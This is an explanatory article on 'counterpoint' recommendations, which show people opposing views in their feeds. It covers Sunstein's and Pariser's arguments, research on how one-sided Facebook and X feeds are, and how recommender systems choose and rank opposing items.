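# Counterpoint recommendations: showing people opposing views in their feeds, and whether it works

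## What is a counterpoint recommendation, and why was it proposed?

A counterpoint recommendation is an article, post or video that a website or app shows someone because it takes a different side from the one they hold or are reading. The website or app labels it as a different view. The Washington Post added such a feature to its website in 2017. It ended certain opinion pieces with the heading "Counterpoint" and a headline and link to a piece offering "a different view on the issue", as MediaPost's *'Washington Post' Launches 'Counterpoint' To Opinion Pieces* reported.

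Before the feature existed, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in his book *Republic.com* (2001) that partisan websites should link to their opponents. Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser asked search engine and social network companies to show people views that challenge them. Both men were reacting to websites beginning to tailor what each visitor sees.

### How a feed puts items in order

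A recommender is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees in a feed, a news app or a list of results. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) lists the usual ways of matching items to people: by what the item is about, by what other users liked, by what the site knows about the user, or by a mixture of these. Users sometimes set the criteria themselves, but more often the site sets them from data it collects or infers. The method that relies on other users is called collaborative filtering, and *Republic.com 2.0* (Sunstein, 2007) explains it with newspaper columnists. People who like the liberal Paul Krugman also tend to like the liberal Anthony Lewis, so the recommender suggests Lewis to a reader who likes Krugman.

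Engagement-based ranking estimates from past behaviour how likely a user is to click, like, share, comment on or keep watching each item in a pool of candidates. It then adds the estimates for each item into a score and sorts the items by score. Pariser, in MPR News' *The reason your feed became an echo chamber* (2016), said that most algorithms are meant to increase engagement and the attention users give the platform.

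Suppose a site ranks articles by expected engagement, counting a click as one point and a comment as five. A reader has a 20% chance of clicking on an article she agrees with and a 2% chance of commenting, so it scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30. For an article from the other side, the chances are 8% and 3%, so it scores 0.23. The agreeable article ranks higher, even though nobody gave the software any information about her politics. But if the opposing article is infuriating enough to double her chance of commenting to 6%, it scores 0.38 and moves to the top. Engagement-based ranking can therefore bury opposing views, but it can also promote the ones most likely to start a fight.

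Researchers call content like-minded when its source or stance is on the user's political side, and opposing, or cross-cutting, when the source or stance is on the other side. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose information that agrees with what they already think. People would do this without any recommender, and recommenders learn from the clicks that result.

A counterpoint recommendation is a kind of diversity nudge, which changes the order, placement or presentation of items to make varied viewpoints easier to choose without forbidding any. Reuver, Mattis and colleagues (2021), in *Are we human, or are we users?*, compare such nudges to a cafeteria that puts healthy food within easier reach but still sells the rest. Bridging-based ranking is a different remedy. It ranks items by how much people who normally disagree both approve of them, so it may favour an article that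 both sides like but that opposes neither.

The labels on items can also mean different things. A stance label gives the side an item takes on the issue, while a source-slant label gives the outlet's general political leaning, whatever the item argues. A conservative magazine's case for legalising cannabis would get the stance label "for legalisation" and the source-slant label "right". The Post's design paired each link with the article on the screen, so a conservative who had just read a liberal column would get a conservative reply, which for her is like-minded content.

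### Measuring a change of heart

Issue polarization is how far apart people's positions on policy are. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a party or group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Suppose a Democrat rates Democrats 75 and Republicans 25, a gap of 50. If she rates them 75 and 28 after a month with opposing articles in her feed, the gap falls to 47. It would also fall to 47 if she still rated Republicans 25 but lowered her rating of Democrats to 72. If an experiment reports only the gap, readers can't tell whether she warmed to Republicans or cooled towards her own party.

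Researchers compare effects measured on different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. Suppose ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 points. An effect of 0.03 SD is then 0.03 × 25 = 0.75 of a point, which would raise an average rating from 25 to 25.75. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person in the exact middle of the group who moved up by that amount would pass about one person in a hundred.

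Such a small average can come from a larger effect on a few people. Suppose researchers offer opposing articles to 1,000 people and only 100 read them. If those 100 warm by 7.5 points and nobody else changes, the average over all 1,000 is again 0.75. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered or assigned a treatment, counting those who ignored it. A platform needs this number to know what the feature would do across its users. Dividing it by the share who read the articles gives the effect of reading them (0.75 ÷ 0.10 = 7.5), as long as the offer has no effect on people who ignore it.

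Exposure to opposing views may also make things worse by causing backlash, a move further from the opposing side in opinion or feeling. Some researchers call this backfire or a boomerang effect. Backlash is easy to confuse with indifference, but *#Republic* (Sunstein, 2017) describes an American experiment, whose data were still coming in, that shows the difference. The people least convinced about climate change expected an average of 3.6 °F of warming by 2100. When the researchers told them that scientists now predicted only 1 to 5 °F, their average estimate fell to 2.6 °F. When they were told 7 to 11 °F, it did not change. The higher forecast failed to persuade them, but it would have caused backlash only if their estimate had fallen below 3.6 °F.

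### Sunstein's case for unplanned encounters

In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) worried about people who do their own filtering. He borrowed the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's phrase "the Daily Me" for a news package that a person designs entirely in advance. He agreed that this would be convenient, but argued that it could not supply two things a mixed society needs: people should come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should have some experiences in common.

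He modeled his proposal on public streets. American courts require governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, so people on their way to work run into protests they never asked to see. He thought newspapers and the evening news did the same on a larger scale. Someone who buys a paper for one story also sees the others on the page, including opinion columns. Partisan websites didn't offer this kind of exposure, since they very rarely linked to sites with opposing views.

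The other half of the argument is that people who hear only their own side become more extreme. Social psychologists had found in more than a dozen countries that when people who lean one way talk together, they end up leaning further that way, an effect called group polarization. Most of the arguments they hear favour the side they already lean towards, and they also shift to keep their standing with one another. In 2007 Sunstein added that people who are unsure stay near the middle until somebody agrees with them, and then grow confident.

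Sunstein and his colleagues had observed this in Colorado. They put residents of liberal Boulder into groups of five or six to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, and did the same in conservative Colorado Springs. Each person gave an anonymous opinion before and after. The Boulder groups moved left, the Colorado Springs groups moved right, and people's views within each town became more alike. This is only partial evidence for counterpoint recommendations, because talking with neighbours is quite different from scrolling through a feed, and Sunstein's account has no mixed groups to show whether hearing the other side would have prevented the shift.

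His study of federal judges comes closer, because the three judges who hear an appeal together are chosen at random. In politically contested cases, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. When judges sat only with colleagues from their own side, Sunstein reported, that 13-point difference often grew to 30 or 40 points. So one colleague from the other side seems to have a large effect on how judges vote. But judges have to hear each other's arguments and decide a case together, while people can ignore a link.

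There were exceptions. Who the judges sat with made no difference on abortion or the death penalty, or in one appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, where Sunstein said the two camps hated each other. He suggested that people stop listening when they see those who disagree as a different kind of person. He expected that an audience seated by party, with the division made obvious, would probably become more extreme even after hearing both sides. Labelling a link as coming from the other side risks making the division obvious in the same way.

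Sunstein's proposals for addressing the problem changed, but he always preferred voluntary action. *Cass Sunstein, Part 4*, a critical post by the blogger loquitur, quotes at length from an essay that lists measures ranging from disclosure and voluntary codes, through public subsidy, to "must carry" rules that would make highly partisan sites point to opposing ones. According to Nieman Reports' *Dangers Lie Beneath the Promise of the Internet*, Sunstein's main concern about compulsion was that site managers might respond by avoiding controversial subjects.

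By 2008 Sunstein had dropped the idea of legal mandates, calling them bad ideas and unconstitutional in an interview quoted by Farley (2009) in *Cass Sunstein once considered a “Fairness Doctrine” of sorts for the Internet*. But he still wanted sites to link to opposing views. In 2007 he asked magazines such as the conservative *National Review* and the liberal *New Republic* to agree to link to each other respectfully, because liberal blogs that linked to conservative ones typically did so to ridicule them. When McEvers (2017), in *'#Republic' Author Describes How Social Media Hurts Democracy*, imagined a Facebook slider for more or less serendipity, Sunstein was delighted and also proposed "an opposing viewpoint button". He liked the stronger version too, in which Facebook would show opposing views by default.

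### Pariser's filter bubble

The reader Sunstein described in 2001 built her own Daily Me. By 2011, Pariser, then president of the campaign group MoveOn.org, thought software was building it for her, and he called the result a filter bubble. *The Filter Bubble* (Pariser, 2011), the slides for a London lecture on his book of that name, describes three things that were new about it. It is "unique" because nobody else gets the same selection, "invisible" because people cannot see what the software left out, and "passive" because they never chose to enter it. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Pariser gave the example of two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips.

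As a remedy, he proposed that the people who write ranking software take on editorial responsibility. In a talk transcribed by Digitalcast, he said that newspapers had once neglected their civic duties but had learned to do better, and that these programmers could too. Their software should rank by more than relevance and also show people things that are "uncomfortable or challenging or important", including other points of view.

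The two diagnoses, if either is right, call for different remedies. (How one-sided people's feeds really are is a separate, empirical question.) Putting an opposing item in the feed solves most of the problem if software is hiding the other side from people who would happily read it, but people who avoid the other side by choice will scroll past it. Weinberger (2017) makes this objection to Sunstein in *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, a review of *#Republic*. He argues that a Clinton supporter who finds Trump material in her feed is unlikely to read it, for the same reasons that Sunstein says echo chambers form. Sunstein's answer, in the McEvers interview, was that many Americans also want to see things that challenge them, a claim about behaviour that experiments can test.

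### Four aims

People who propose counterpoint recommendations tend to promise several benefits. The Post's editorial page editor, Fred Hiatt, hoped for better-informed readers and for dialogue. Sunstein wanted people to learn from each other, compromise, and stop seeing opponents as "enemies who are crazy people or dupes". These are at least four aims, and each needs its own test.

A better-informed choice means that readers know the other side's arguments, whatever they conclude. Tolerance means accepting that opponents may hold their views in good faith and are entitled to argue for them. Less hostility means less negative feeling toward opponents, which the feeling thermometer measures. More moderate opinions would mean less issue polarization.

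A supporter of rent control might follow a recommended link to a sharp column against it. Afterwards she can state the landlords' case accurately, which meets the first aim. But she supports rent control as firmly as before, which misses the last aim, and the columnist's tone has made her like his side a little less, which sets back the third. A warm profile of a family who vote the other way might make her like that side more but teach her nothing about housing.

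Moderation is the most debatable of the four. As Weinberger notes, Sunstein grants that extreme views are not always bad, since abolitionists' views were extreme in their time. A site that tries to change minds also takes on a different role from one that offers a choice of views. When asked in 2017 whether Facebook should look for the messengers most likely to sway each user, Sunstein wanted more time to think. Offering opposing viewpoints seemed more neutral to him than telling people they were wrong, but he agreed that users could opt in to the bolder version.

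### Which diversity?

People who want "diversity" in the news may want different things, depending on what role they think citizens should play. Helberger groups these aims by four views of democracy. A country where 80% of people favour a new motorway and 20% oppose it can illustrate the differences.

On the liberal view, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know, and their main duty is to vote. A liberal recommender gives them what they ask for and lets them adjust the settings. It may not deliberately exclude anyone's opinion, but nobody has a right to an audience, and popular views can take up more room. A reader may choose to see only motorway news from engineers, and Helberger points out that a filter bubble can be an "expertise bubble". A button that shows opposing viewpoints fits this view, but a counterpoint that arrives unasked, for reasons the reader cannot see or change,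 does not.

Under the participatory view, citizens should take a more active part in politics. A recommender should therefore represent the main viewpoints in fair proportion, roughly four articles to one in this case. It should also prod people who stick to left-wing or right-wing content to look beyond it. The writing may be emotional if that gets people involved.

Counterpoint recommendations fit best with the deliberative view, in which citizens form their opinions by weighing them against conflicting ones. Under this view, the two sides of the motorway question get equal space, however many people support each. Which articles count as diverse also depends on the reader, because they must challenge her own views, and finding them requires data about her. Helberger adds that the tone should be calm and that readers should know how the selection works, so that they do not mistake it for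 the whole debate.

A critical recommender would show the views of people whom neither camp quotes, perhaps the residents of a caravan site on the route, and would let them be provocative. Linking an established left-wing view to an established right-wing one does little for them. Chander made a similar complaint about Sunstein's idea of shared experiences in *Whose Republic?* (2002). He wrote that the general press Sunstein admired was, for members of minorities, a "Daily Them", a picture of society with the majority at its centre.

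Helberger does not rank the four, and her list leaves room for others. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticizes writers on news recommenders for leaning on liberal and deliberative theory and often ignoring agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and should be kept civil. An agonist would have no reason to call a counterpoint a failure if its readers still disagreed as strongly as before.

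## How one-sided are feeds to begin with?

Sunstein and Pariser assumed that people online see too little of the other side. For years outsiders couldn't check this, because only the platforms had records of what each person's feed contained. That changed with the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook, let academics analyse its internal data.

### Facebook in 2020

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what all active US adult users saw on Facebook between 26 June and 23 September 2020, as background to an experiment on changing people's feeds. About 231 million people in the US used the site every month at the time. Meta's researchers worked on the study, but the company could not block the results.

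Facebook's existing software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers counted users above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. They gave each page or group the average score of its audience. They counted friends, pages and groups as liberal at 0.4 or below, conservative at 0.6 or above, and neither in between.

The median user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. Most of the rest came from sources in the middle. The like-minded share was similar for political posts (55%) and for news (47%). People saw much more of their own side than of the other, but only about a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and 23.1% got less than a quarter from them. The mix was similar for people who used Facebook every day.

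Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. Suppose someone with a typical feed sees 250 posts a day. About 17 of them are political, and about nine of those come from like-minded sources. If opposing sources supply 15% of her political posts, as they do of her feed as a whole, two or three of the 17 come from them. A counterpoint feature that appeared only beside political posts would leave the other 233 posts unchanged.

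These figures classify posts by who posted them, not by what they argued. A conservative cousin's holiday photos count as opposing content for a liberal, while a liberal page's link to a conservative column counts as like-minded even if the page is mocking the column. The method also has no category for moderate users, so it counts someone who scores 0.49 as liberal and someone who scores 0.51 as conservative.

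Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, put the political share higher, at 18%, but they counted posts whether or not Facebook showed them to anyone, and left out posts by friends. They sampled a tenth of the public pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed, and labelled what those had posted between 2012 and 2023. They also cite research showing that Facebook's changes between 2021 and 2024 made news less visible, so the 2020 figures may overstate how much news people see there now.

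Political news looks more divided than the feed as a whole. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) used data on 208 million US users from the same election. They found that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news, and that one large group of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience. This is consistent with the milder averages for whole feeds, because two people can see many of the same posts from local groups and friends but none of the same political stories.

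### Ranking or following?

If ranking software causes the political division between audiences, changing the software might fix it. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the political news that Facebook users could have seen, because a friend, page or group had posted it, with the news that Facebook put in their feeds. They reported that the audiences were further apart politically after ranking than before.

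Messing, who had studied the same question while working at Facebook, disputed this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). The increase appears when the researchers group stories by website, but on average it disappears when they count each story separately. Messing prefers counting by story because counting by website treats everything on a site as common ground, even though liberals and conservatives may share different *New York Times* columnists and YouTube carries videos from every side. Counting by story makes the division look larger overall, but most of it is already present in what people's friends, pages and groups post, before ranking. By this count, the division after ranking is slightly larger for stories posted by friends and pages, and smaller for stories posted in groups.

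David Lazer, one of the leaders of the disputed study, also attributes much of the segregation to what people follow. He told Northeastern Global News, in *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, that pages and groups drive it much more than contact between individual users does. Similarly, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), which audited Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, found that the algorithm affected the partisan balance of feeds, but that this effect was small compared with the differences between people who followed left-leaning accounts and those who followed right-leaning ones.

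All this fits Sunstein's view that people filter for themselves better than Pariser's view that software does it without their knowing. But people often find the accounts they follow through recommendations, so the choice of whom to follow isn't entirely their own.

### Posts that people argue with

On X (formerly Twitter), the ranking algorithm may even favour posts that users dislike. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. They also answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security,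 and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

The researchers ranked values by how much each made a post from a followed account more likely to reach "For You". They then compared this ranking with each participant's own ranking of the values. A score of 1 means that the two rankings match, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from among these ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. The conflict was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the score was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but very slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

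Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Participants of both parties tended to like and repost content that fitted their values, but the match for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who often replies to posts they disagree with would then be shown more of them.

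The evidence for this explanation is thin, though it is plausible. The engagement data contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) are replies. The researchers say nobody has yet tested the mechanism with an experiment. A simpler explanation may also account for part of the gap between the parties. Across the whole sample, the algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring. That would suit Republicans better on average, regardless of who replied to which posts.

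A post can also clash with a reader's values without expressing an opposing political view. Someone who cares little for tradition might dislike a post about church weddings from a person who votes as she does.

X may have changed since the study. After it came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had cut recommendations of this kind of "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026).

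### Seven weeks with and without the algorithm

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran in the US in the summer of 2023 to find out how X's algorithm affects people's opinions. They paid active users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random, and 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

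Some participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Politics took up about half of both, far more than on Facebook. The algorithm's largest effect was on who was speaking:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative political posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal political posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
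| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on current issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they gave more priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 SD. These are all intention-to-treat effects.

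Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was switched off. They can't rule out that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were different from those who hadn't.

Switching the algorithm on or off didn't change affective polarization. The researchers combined it with party loyalty into one measure, which changed by less than 0.01 SD in either case. So a feed can change what people think about a war or a prosecution without changing how they feel about the two parties.

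For Democrats, this experiment was something like an accidental test of adding opposing content. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. If half of what they saw was political, that is an increase from about three in a hundred of all posts to about five. Their opinions barely changed. The shift in opinion came from Republicans and independents, many of whom already leaned towards what the algorithm was promoting. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, and two extra posts in a hundred is a small increase. Still, there is no sign here that a larger share of opposing posts brings people closer to the other side.

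### Scarce arguments and plentiful hostility

In all these shares, an insult and a careful argument each count as one post. A feed with many hostile opposing posts and few good opposing arguments could therefore have the same share of "opposing content" as a feed with few hostile posts and many good arguments.

There is good evidence that engagement-based ranking favours hostile political posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets that 806 US users would have seen in Twitter's algorithmic feed in February 2023 with the ten latest from accounts they followed. The users rated each tweet without being told which feed it came from. Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (0.24 SD), and the political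 ones were much angrier (0.75 SD). The algorithmic feed's tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17 SD), though this was measured straight after they read each tweet and may not have lasted. Readers said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

Ranking feeds by what people say they want doesn't solve this. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by users' stated preferences, there was less hostility, but mostly because tweets from the other side had dropped out. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, and he warned in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that it could do little more than echo people's tastes.

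Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. They suggest that users might welcome civil posts from the other side, and that there may have been few among those tweets. The results therefore don't establish that people just don't want to hear from their opponents.

Replies also expose people to opposing views, but replies from the other side tend to be less friendly than those from their own. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, studied 2.4 million replies to posts on X about the 2024 US election. Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the median Republican reply to a Democratic post scored 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the median Democratic reply. The median Democratic reply to a Republican post scored 0.26. These differences are small, and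 most replies were not very toxic.

Opposing news that does reach a feed may come with hostile comments. In *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news*, Magrin, Kobellarz and colleagues (2026) studied 4,584 posts from Facebook pages around Brazil's 2018 presidential election. The pages' own comments were most toxic, on average, when the pages shared news furthest from their usual leaning. Sunstein had earlier noticed liberal blogs treating conservative ones in much the same way.

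None of this measures how many good arguments people see, because a post's tone doesn't show whether its argument is good. But it does cast doubt on any proposal that only sets a target for the amount of opposing content. Suppose a user sees 20 opposing posts a week, 16 of them jeers and four of them arguments. If the platform doubles the number and keeps choosing them by engagement, she will get about 32 jeers and eight arguments. If it instead keeps the number at 20 but replaces eight of the jeers with arguments, she will get eight jeers and 12 arguments. The second feed gives her more to think about and less to be angry at, even though she sees no more opposing posts than before.

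A platform therefore has to decide which opposing items to add as well as how many. It could, for example, use bridging-based ranking to choose them, or hand-pick a reply to a particular article. Either method could fail if people scroll past the items, but it would add something to the feed that engagement-based ranking tends to leave out.

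## How does a feed find an opposing item and present it?

Software picks and presents an opposing item in several steps. It estimates where the reader stands and which side each item takes, checks that an item is on the right subject and worth reading, ranks the candidates, and shows one with a label. Errors in one step carry over to the next. If the software misjudges a reader's politics, it may choose an article she already agrees with and label it as a different view.

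### Estimating the user's position

A site can ask people about their politics or infer them from what they do. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017) used retweets in *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media*. They collected tweets about the US election result from 9 to 12 November 2016 and built a network of 6,764 users, linking any two with at least five retweets between them. Software split the network into two sides and picked out the most retweeted accounts on each.

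The researchers then estimated how many steps it would take, on average, to reach one of the big accounts on each side by starting at a given user and following retweet links at random. Suppose one user's walk reaches the left's big accounts sooner than 90% of users' walks do, but the right's sooner than only 20%. Her score is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

Inferring people's leanings from their retweets works in any language and needs no list of parties or politicians. But it can't classify someone who reads without retweeting, and it measures whom people retweet, which may differ from what they think about a particular question.

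X similarly infers positions for Community Notes, its system in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), X relies only on how volunteers have rated other notes, not on any explicit attributes of the volunteers. Two people who keep rating the same notes differently count as having different perspectives, whatever the reason for their disagreement.

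A single left–right score also hides the topics on which people disagree with their own side. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses nine types of American that the pollster Pew identified from surveys. One type, the "market skeptic Republicans", leans left on technology and taxes. If a recommender classifies such a person as a conservative, it may offer her a left-wing column on taxes that she already agrees with as an opposing view.

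The Washington Post's Counterpoint skipped this step, because it matched each reply to the article on the screen and not to the reader.

### Estimating which side an item takes

The easiest method is to give every article the slant of its outlet. Earl's team did this with ratings from AllSides, a website that rates American news outlets from very liberal (−2) to very conservative (2), so 41 ratings were enough to score 40,000 articles. The drawback is that the label describes the outlet's slant rather than the article's stance. In one of the team's examples, the software recommends an article on ways to prevent another 100,000 coronavirus deaths as a very liberal item because of who published it.

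Software can instead classify the text. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort political articles into left, centre, right and neutral, based on their titles and abstracts. In earlier research, this method had scored 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The study also classified each article's framing, the aspect of a debate it emphasises, such as economic consequences or morality, with a tool that had scored 0.68. Even if every article's general leaning were classified correctly, the label wouldn't show what position the article takes on a particular issue.

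The remaining option is to score an item by who shares it. Garimella and colleagues gave each link the average score of the users who had shared it. If three people at −0.8, −0.6 and 0.2 share an article, it gets −0.4 without anyone having to read it. But the average can mislead. A divisive article shared by ten people at −0.9 and ten at 0.9 scores 0, the same as a mild piece that only moderates share. The average also moves left when liberals share a conservative column in disgust.

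### Matching the topic and screening for quality

An article from the other side is only a counterpoint if it is about the same subject. Earl's team sorted articles into 14 topics, but their sample recommendations show that articles within a topic can still be about different subjects. One simulated user had read two articles on health care, one about online addiction treatment and one attacking Elizabeth Warren's support for "Medicare-for-all". The software recommended an opinion piece on how to defeat the National Rifle Association. It had classified the piece as health care because the piece treats gun control as a public health matter.

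Much finer matching is possible, but it takes more computation. *CrossWeave* (Fang, Hirave and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that displays related posts beside the one a user is reading. A related post must deal with a specific claim, stance or concern in the post being read. A language model judges each pair of posts in advance, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of posts. Three hundred comments make about 45,000 pairs, and 3,000 would make about 4.5 million, so the system can't yet handle live traffic.

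Garimella's team used a hashtag to set the topic, so every link was about the election. They favoured articles that mentioned people, places and things the user hadn't tweeted about, which adds variety but makes the articles less likely to respond directly to the user's tweets.

Garimella and colleagues used popularity as a proxy for quality. They ranked each link by the highest retweet count of any tweet containing it, reasoning that popular content is probably good. That assumption is weak because angry political posts do well under engagement-based ranking, so this method could select a widely shared insult from the other side.

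The CrossWeave team used the language model to judge whether a post adds something, such as new evidence, a counterargument or a proposed solution. Even people find this hard to score, and Fang and colleagues call such judgements "value-laden, subjective, and likely gameable". They also worry about accidentally suppressing some viewpoints. For example, if a model consistently underrates arguments from religious belief, the posts it selects for secular readers will leave out much of what religious opponents think. The task is easier for a newspaper, because its editors have already approved everything on its opinion pages.

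### Why the most opposing item may be the wrong choice

The software can then combine these estimates into a score for each article. Suppose a user stands at −0.6 and four articles are available. The score weights relevance at 0.3 and distance from the user at 0.7. The largest possible distance on the scale is 2, so the software halves each distance to put it between 0 and 1, like relevance.

| Article | Relevance | Stance | Half the distance | Score | Chance of acceptance | Score with acceptance |
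|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.9 | 0.302 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.9 | 0.272 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.338 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.1 | 0.203 |

Article D, for instance, scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. Relevance alone would rank the articles A, B, C, D, but the score ranks them D, C, A, B, so the user gets the article that is both furthest from her views and least relevant.

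If she has only a 10% chance of accepting D, the top slot is mostly wasted on it. The last column therefore multiplies the distance part by the chance of acceptance. D falls to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.203, and the order becomes C, A, B, D. Article C comes from the other side of the scale but is close enough to the middle that she has a 50% chance of accepting it.

Small errors can change this result. If C's true chance of acceptance is below about 0.39, A should come first, and a feature meant to show opposing views would recommend an article further left than the user. The formula also ignores direction, so A and B score the same for being 0.1 away from her, although A lies further out on her own side. A designer could fix this by excluding everything on the user's side of zero, which would leave C and D.

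Acceptance also has a subtler drawback. A user who always gets C and never D may come to believe that her opponents are all as mild as C. She might like them more as a result, but she wouldn't be better informed about what they want.

The example simplifies a method from Garimella's paper. To estimate acceptance, the researchers grouped users by score and did the same for links. For each pairing of a user group with a link group, they divided the number of retweets by the number of exposures. If users near −0.6 had seen 200 links near 0.9 and retweeted 20, the estimated chance of acceptance would be 0.1. Retweeting is a demanding test, since someone can learn from an article without wanting to endorse it. The estimate will also be unreliable for the people the feature is meant for, who have rarely seen anything from the other side.

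The researchers didn't multiply the factors together. They ranked the links separately in five lists:

- how far a link might pull the user towards the other side, looking at what the other side's most retweeted accounts had shared
- how exclusively one side had shared it
- the chance of acceptance
- topic
- popularity

The final order kept links as close as possible to their places in the five lists, with some lists weighted more than others.

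To test the method, the researchers chose two links for each user from a pool of 10,210. They chose one by giving 60% of the weight to the lists that favour opposing content, and the other by giving 60% to acceptance. They messaged about 6,700 Twitter users and got 93 valid replies. When asked which item they enjoyed, 51 people picked the high-acceptance link and 19 picked the opposing one. When asked which they disagreed with, 22 picked the high-acceptance link and 57 picked the opposing one.

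Changing the weights changed the recommendations in the intended direction. But Garimella and colleagues ultimately wanted an item that people disagree with and still enjoy, and they managed that for seven of the 93. The other numbers are also uncertain, because only 1.4% of the people contacted replied and the high-acceptance link was always on the left of the page, which may have gained it some votes.

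### Widening the pool before ranking

Large recommenders usually work in stages, because scoring every item carefully for every user would take too long. A fast stage called candidate generation cuts thousands or millions of items down to a short list, and a slower stage scores and ranks that list. If the fast stage picks items similar to what the user has read, it may discard the opposing ones before the ranking stage can promote them.

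In the example above, suppose the fast stage keeps only the two most relevant articles, A and B. No choice of weights can then bring back C or D. The formula that favors distance ranks A first, so the user's "opposing view" comes from her own side. Hardy and colleagues cite earlier research that found that, in practice, re-ranking did little for diversity when the pool was homogeneous. Two recent designs therefore add diversity in the fast stage.

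Hardy's team describes each article by its content, category, sentiment, political leaning and framing. A model uses the descriptions of the articles a user has read to predict the description of the next one. Before searching for articles that match this prediction, the software picks some of the five parts at random and reverses them by multiplying the numbers that represent them by −1. If the prediction is a cheerful left-leaning story about hospitals and the software reverses the leaning, the search moves away from left-leaning stories. Designers can set how many parts to reverse and how often.

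The researchers tried this on data from Microsoft News, an aggregator that carries many publishers. For one type of reader, who mostly read about things other than politics, they reversed four of the five parts every time. The share of neutral political articles among the candidates rose from 15% to 49%, while left-leaning articles rose only from 2% to 5% and right-leaning ones from 1% to 4%. These readers would get many more political articles, but most of the added ones would be neutral. Reversing a leaning moves the search away from one side but doesn't guarantee that it will find articles from the opposing side.

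A much cruder method did better on the team's measure of how well candidates fit Helberger's deliberative ideal. Sorting all the articles into 50 clusters and picking one at random from each scored 0.869, while the new design scored 0.561 at best. Hardy and colleagues reply that designers can adjust their design between personal taste and diversity without retraining the model. This is a fair point for a general news app, but neither method is precise enough for a feature that has to find a reply to a particular article.

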